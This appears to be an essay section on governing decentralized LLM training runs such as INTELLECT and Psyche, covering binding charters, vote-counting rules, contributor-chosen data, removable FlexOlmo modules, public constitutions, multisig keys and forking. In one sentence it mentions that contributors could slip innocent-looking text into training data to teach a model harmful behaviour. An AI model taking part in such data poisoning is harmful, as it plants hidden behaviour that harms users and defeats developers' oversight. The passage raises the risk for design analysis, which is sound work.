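I think how much say GPU contributors should have depends partly on the terms on which they supplied the GPUs. A data centre that Nous pays has sold a service, and it has no more claim to a say over the model's refusals than the electricity company does. A volunteer who lent a server for free is owed honest information, including notice of any large change to the plan while there is still time to leave. That doesn't entitle the volunteer to a veto over the recipe, and the volunteer's claim is no stronger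 than the claims of people who gave nothing but are affected by the model. Speakers of the languages that Nous removed from FineWeb-2 had more reason to care about Consilience's data mix than most of the companies whose GPUs trained the model, and there is no sign that Nous asked them either.

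## What a run would need to change to give contributors a say

Prime Intellect or Nous Research could give GPU owners a say without changing how the machines train together. Either company could bind itself to published terms, let contributors vote, let them train on their own data, or share the keys that control the run. It could also ask the public about the model's values, which would give influence to people who own no GPUs.

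### Terms that bind the company

Both companies announced a plan before they asked for GPUs, but either could change it afterwards. A charter would commit the company to its plan. The company would publish the data mix, training objective, stopping conditions and licence before anyone pledged a machine, and contributors would be released from their pledges if the company broke those terms.

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter similarly charge backers only if a project reaches its target. GPU pledges are easier to make conditional than pledges of money, because contributors deliver the computation over weeks and can stop at any point. But contributors need a reliable way to notice that the terms have changed. INTELLECT-2's machines compared the weights they downloaded with a checksum from the training cluster. They could also have compared the task list and reward settings with checksums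 in a charter, and stopped work if they didn't match. But contributors couldn't have used checksums to verify that the trusted cluster trained only on the listed tasks.

Psyche's coordinator contract stores metadata about each run, so it could also store the charter's checksums. Its rule requiring a minimum number of nodes would give contributors some leverage if they withdrew together. If a charter set the minimum at 16 nodes for a run with 24, the owners of nine nodes could halt the run by leaving. Nous could look for replacements, but the replacements' software would find the same mismatch.

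The terms are hard to write well. Fixed percentages would have forbidden the mix that Jaghouar and colleagues introduced at step 74,700 of INTELLECT-1, even if it improved the model, while a charter that let the company adjust the data as it saw fit would have set no limits. A workable clause might require a week's notice and forbid cutting any dataset's share by more than half. That would have allowed the reduction in code from 20% to 10%, but not the removal of DCLM-baseline and OpenWebMath, and owners who disliked the reduction could have left before it took effect.

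Stopping rules need similar care. If Nous had promised to train Consilience on all 20 trillion tokens, it would have had to keep spending on a recipe it had begun to doubt. It could more sensibly have promised that, if it stopped early, it would explain why and publish the last checkpoint under a named licence.

Contributors can't enforce the licence by withdrawing, because the company releases the finished model after their work is over. But in these runs their machines hold complete copies of the weights. If the charter licensed every checkpoint to them in advance, any of them could legally publish a copy that the company tried to withhold. The advance licence wouldn't cover post-training the company later did on its own machines.

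Neither company appears to have offered terms like these. Prime Intellect's *Contribution Guidelines* are for people who contribute compute to its pools, and include headings on enforcement and reporting. A charter could accompany them and set out the company's own duties.

### Votes on the data mix

Suppose five contributors to a pretraining run have to decide how much of its text should be in languages other than English.

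| Contributor | Share of the compute | Non-English text wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 20% |
| E | 10% | 30% |

The result depends heavily on how the company counts the votes. The last column assumes a run of 1 trillion tokens, like INTELLECT-1.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Non-English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, weighted by compute | 0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 30 | 6.5% | 65 billion |
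| Median, weighted by compute | Owners of 65% of the compute want 0 | 0% | None |
| Mean, one vote each | (0 + 0 + 10 + 20 + 30) / 5 | 12% | 120 billion |
| Median, one vote each | Middle of 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10% | 100 billion |

Whoever picks the rule decides whether the model learns much of any other language, and a charter would have to set the rule before anyone knew the result of the vote.

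The means also reward exaggeration. If E asked for 100% instead of 30%, the compute-weighted mean would rise from 6.5% to 13.5%, which is closer to what E wants. D would have the same reason to ask for 100%, and C would then ask for 0% to pull the mean back down. The mean would settle at 20%, about three times the figure from honest requests, although the owners of most of the compute wanted 0%.

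Using the median vote removes this temptation to exaggerate. If E's vote rose from 30% to 100%, the middle of the five votes would still be 10%. But a median works better for a single number than for a whole mix. Suppose three voters divide a run among web pages, code and mathematics. The first asks for 60% web pages, 30% code and 10% mathematics, the second for 10, 60 and 30%, and the third for 30, 10 and 60%. The median for each kind of text is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. The company would have to scale them up, which gives voters some reason to exaggerate again. Votes on task weights in reinforcement learning would have the same problem, since INTELLECT-3 had six domains to balance.

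One vote per contributor is also easy to cheat. INTELLECT-2 identified contributors by cryptographic address, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like. If A registered two more and voted for 0% with each, the seven votes would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the median would fall from 10% to 0%. If E instead registered four more and voted for 30% with each, the median would rise to 30%. Each address would need a suitable machine behind it, but an owner of several servers could register them separately.

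If each contributor had one vote, a person could get extra votes by joining under several identities. The company could prevent this by checking who people are, but that conflicts with letting anyone join. One vote per contributor would have been realistic for INTELLECT-1, which had 30 contributors, or on Psyche's test network, where Nous approved the suppliers. It would have been much riskier in INTELLECT-2, which anyone could join.

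Weighting votes by compute makes extra addresses useless, because 40% of the compute spread over four addresses is still 40%. But it lets the largest suppliers decide, since A and B together always outweigh the others, and C, D and E could never move the weighted median by themselves. A compromise would be to weight each vote by the square root of the compute, which would give A about twice E's weight (6.3 against 3.2) instead of four times. However, if A split its machines among four addresses with 10% each, its total weight would double to 12.6, so the compromise also needs identity checks.

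Compute-weighted votes would have to count past work as well as current work. If they counted only the machines running on the day of the vote, someone could have rented 15 eight-GPU servers for that day, for less than $6,000, and outvoted the 14 nodes INTELLECT-1 had at its peak. Prime Intellect's ledger recorded contributions over time, so INTELLECT-2 could have used it to weight votes. Psyche's contract keeps a list of participants, but Nous doesn't describe it as keeping a running total of their work.

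The result of a vote also depends on who chooses the options. Nous's trial models would have been good options, because contributors could have compared what each candidate mix produced before choosing. Turnout might have been low, judging by the silence on Nous Research's forum. People may take more interest when a vote has consequences, but a company would still need a default for when hardly anyone votes.

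Neither company has held a vote of this kind. The closest working example is Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for machine-learning work. Accounts with large deposits of its token score the workers, and the network lowers any score above the level that half of the deposited tokens support, which amounts to a weighted median. These scores determine who gets paid, but whoever designs the task still chooses the data.

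### Training on data that contributors choose

Contributors could also choose their own data instead of voting. In INTELLECT-1 all nodes drew their data from one mix, but DiLoCo doesn't require this. If the five contributors ran nodes in proportion to their compute and each trained on the mix they wanted, about 6.5% of all the text would be non-English, which equals the compute-weighted mean. Contributors could exaggerate in the same way, for example by training only on Portuguese.

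Letting contributors train on their own data would have an uncertain effect on model quality. Douillard and colleagues, who devised DiLoCo, reported that it works well when workers train on different kinds of data. But they tested models much smaller than those in these runs, using sorted portions of a single web crawl, and contributors' own collections could differ far more. Contributors could also use innocent-looking text to teach the model harmful behavior.

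Psyche could already take data from contributors' machines. When Nous Research announced the network, it wrote that participants could keep their data private by running their own data server. This conflicts with its plan to check work by recomputing it, because one machine can't repeat another's work without access to the same text. Contributors could therefore choose data that others can inspect, but private data would need some other check.

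Another approach is to train whole models separately and merge them. In the INTELLECT-2 report, Jaghouar and colleagues suggest this as future work for reinforcement learning. Groups of machines would train models in different kinds of reasoning, and Prime Intellect would merge them at the end or repeatedly during training. They call it an open question whether merging works for reasoning. They wanted to use about ten times more computing power. They don't mention letting the groups decide what to train on, though the design would make this easy.

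Experiments at Ai2 show that simple merging can reduce performance. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text, continued training separate copies on mathematics, code and educational text, and then tried several ways of combining them. In the table below, the averages cover 24 tasks, and the maths column combines two tests.

| Model | Average score | Maths score |
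|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Copy trained on mathematics | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Average of all the copies' weights | 39.6 | 17.5 |
| Average of the copies' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| One model trained on everything, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| One model trained on everything, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Averaging the weights lost most of what the mathematics copy had learned, so a contributor who had spent weeks on mathematics would have found little of that work in the merged model. Shi and colleagues think the copies had drifted too far from one another and from the starting model.

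FlexOlmo avoids this by giving each data owner a separate part of the model to train. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative modules and a component called a router decides which of them handle each token. An owner contributes a module in four steps:

1. The owner downloads the public model.
2. The owner adds a second copy of certain layers, which becomes the new module, and freezes the rest of the model, including the original copy.
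3. The owner trains the new module on private data while it works alongside the frozen original. The router also learns when to use it.
4. The owner sends back the module and its entry in the router, and keeps the data.

For each token, the router gives every module a weight, and the model adds up the weighted outputs of the highest-ranked modules. If the public module had a weight of 0.7 and produced the value 4 at some point in the calculation, and a news module had a weight of 0.3 and produced 6, the result would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6.

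Modules trained alongside the same frozen original fit together later, even though their owners never exchanged anything. When modules were trained without the frozen original and the router wasn't tuned afterward, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The measured loss in quality is modest. FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below a model trained on all the data together, but that model used twice as much computation, and at equal computation FlexOlmo was 1.5 points ahead. In a later test with three modules, it beat an ordinary model of the same family by 3 points but needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer.

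One group at Ai2 trained all the modules, and anyone could once download most of the supposedly private datasets, so the experiment didn't involve separate owners with different aims. It also measured knowledge, skill, and news and poetry writing, but not refusals or opinions.

A single INTELLECT-1 contributor could train a module. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens. Ai2 trained the public model on 1 trillion tokens in three days with 512 H100s, and at that rate a module would have taken about 1,800 GPU-hours. An eight-GPU server would need about 10 days, or perhaps 20 with the extra work of running the frozen module. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost between $3,700 and $7,400.

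Owners could also withdraw their data later by having their module removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model wrote worse news articles but did nearly as well as before on unrelated tasks. Removal would also give some protection against bad data, since the publisher could drop a module that turned out to cause harmful behavior. In a DiLoCo run, nobody can remove a contributor's data, because it blends into the shared weights.

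Sharing a module instead of a dataset doesn't guarantee secrecy. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of each and had it generate ten continuations. It reproduced the next passage almost exactly for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for the copy trained on mathematics alone and 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

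Under this design, contributors would control their own modules, but the coordinating organisation would still train the public model and decide which modules to include by default. Users who downloaded the model could choose different ones. Neither company describes anything like this in its software, and Nous rejected a mixture-of-experts design for Consilience, so this would take the most new work of the changes discussed here.

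### Asking a wider public about values

A company might prefer to ask a sample of the wider public about values. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, working at the developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group. They built on Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The list of principles is called the constitution, and the model's picks are used to train the final model.

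"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started them off with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one. In total, they proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

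Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. To choose principles that appealed to both, Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), well below the cut-off of 0.723. If the first group were twice as large as the second, the statement would fail even though about 77% of all participants supported it. A statement with 90% and 80% support scores 0.72 and narrowly misses.

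Voters largely agreed on most statements. By the researchers' measure of division, a typical one split them about seven to one. The resulting public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's and put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public-constitution model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. But its answers to political survey questions were slightly further from those of every American political group, by 2 to 3 points, probably because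 it declined to give opinions more often. Human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmful the two models were.

The experiment shows that public input can be used in training without an obvious loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked for, because Huang and colleagues didn't test this directly. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle. The method also doesn't rank the principles, so the model has to resolve conflicts between them itself.

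The researchers still made many of the choices. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, merged similar statements by hand and removed those they thought irrelevant. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do so. A model that uses software tools, as INTELLECT-3 does, might be able to, so whether to include that statement would now be a question about values.

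Another difficulty, raised in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus formula softens this by effectively letting each group that Polis identifies veto a statement, but it protects only those groups. If 3% of participants spoke Navajo and were spread across both groups, their objections would hardly change either percentage.

Prime Intellect already has much of what it would need to use a public constitution. Some of INTELLECT-3's environments use a language model as a judge, and another environment could have a judge score answers against the constitution's principles. TOPLOC could confirm that a contributor's machine had run the right judge, since it checks which model processed a text. Someone would still have to decide how much weight those scores should get relative to correct mathematics, and the public could vote on that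 as well. Nous Research could use the principles to write examples for supervised fine-tuning, which it added to Psyche's trainer in 2025. But a constitution that applies to everyone would fit poorly with Nous's aim of aligning Hermes to each user.

### Shared keys and the right to branch

Charters and votes bind a company only if it can't override the result. On Solana and similar blockchains, a shared wallet (a multisig) requires several people to sign before an instruction takes effect. CrunchDAO, which runs its own protocol on Solana, strongly recommends that its coordinator node operators use one for security and shared control. If all the keys belong to a company's own staff, the wallet protects the company against theft but gives outsiders no influence.

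To share control of Psyche's coordinator contract, Nous would have to put the account that can change it under a wallet with outside keyholders. Suppose Nous holds two of five keys, and the others go to the largest GPU supplier, a person the smaller suppliers elect, and a university. If changes require three signatures, Nous needs one outsider's agreement, but the three outsiders could also change the run without Nous. If changes require four, the holders of any two keys can block one, which suits rare decisions such as replacing the contract's code.

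Under the higher threshold, if two of the five keyholders lost their keys, nobody could change the contract again, even to fix a serious fault. Shared keys also slow emergency repairs, so a run might let Nous pause training on its own but require outside signatures to change the data or restart with new settings.

Keys protect only what the contract controls. If Nous supplied the training text from its own server, it could change the files without asking anyone. To prevent this, the contract would need to hold a checksum of the data, and each machine would have to reject files that didn't match it.

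Sharing control of an INTELLECT-2 run would be harder and would require a substantial redesign. A shared wallet could perhaps be recorded as the compute pool's owner, but that wouldn't share control of the orchestrator's tasks or the weight updates. Contributors' software would have to reject tasks that lacked enough signatures, and another party would have to run part of the trusted cluster or repeat some of its calculations.

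Contributors who still lost an argument could copy the run and continue it differently if they had a recent checkpoint, the code, the data, permission to use them and enough GPUs. The Ethereum blockchain split this way in 2016 after a dispute over whether to reverse a theft, and both versions still exist.

Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's intermediate checkpoints, data and code, which is nearly everything contributors would have needed, apart from GPUs, to continue the run themselves. Contributors who objected to the change of data mix at step 74,700 could have trained the last 200 billion tokens on the old mix in about 23,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $45,000 at $2 an hour. This would have taken about 24 days with 35% of the run's peak computing power, the share that C, D and E hold in the voting example. It would also have produced a comparison of the two mixes, which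 Prime Intellect never made.

On Psyche, dissenters could start from the checkpoint saved after the latest epoch. According to Nous Research, each machine builds up its own momentum during training, so a downloaded copy of the weights lacks it. That shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because machines that join at the start of an epoch also begin from the shared model. The missing licence on the Consilience checkpoints is a bigger obstacle. INTELLECT-2 would also have needed a small change, since its relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights. At 62 gigabytes each, 100 versions would have filled a modest 6.2 terabytes.

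Branching divides the available GPUs, and two half-trained models may be less useful than one finished model, so the right to branch may matter mostly as a threat. A company has more reason to listen to contributors who can leave with the latest weights and continue training than to contributors who can only switch off their machines.

### What the existing software could carry

| Change | Parts that exist | Work still needed |
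|---|---|---|
| Charter with conditional pledges | Checksums in INTELLECT-2; run metadata and minimum numbers in Psyche's contract | Written terms; software that checks them and stops |
| Votes weighted by compute | Contribution records on Prime Intellect's ledger | Voting code; running totals on Psyche |
| One vote per contributor | Approval of suppliers on Psyche's test network | Voting code; identity checks on an open network |
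| Contributor-chosen data | DiLoCo's separate portions; Psyche's local data option | Declared datasets; working recomputation on Psyche |
| Removable modules | Published FlexOlmo code | New model design and training software at both companies |
| Public constitution | Model judges at Prime Intellect; supervised fine-tuning on Psyche | Recruitment, and tests of whether the model follows the principles |
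| Shared keys | Shared wallets on Solana; pool owner's address on Prime Intellect's ledger | Outside keyholders; signed tasks and a shared cluster at Prime Intellect |
| Right to branch | Published checkpoints and code | A licence for every checkpoint; longer storage |

A charter and a licence for every checkpoint would be the easiest changes to make in a future run, because they mostly require documents and a few checks in software that contributors already install. Letting contributors choose data on Psyche depends on working recomputation. A public constitution does not depend on any of the other changes, and it is the only one that would work equally well for a model like INTELLECT-3, which a company trained on a single cluster.
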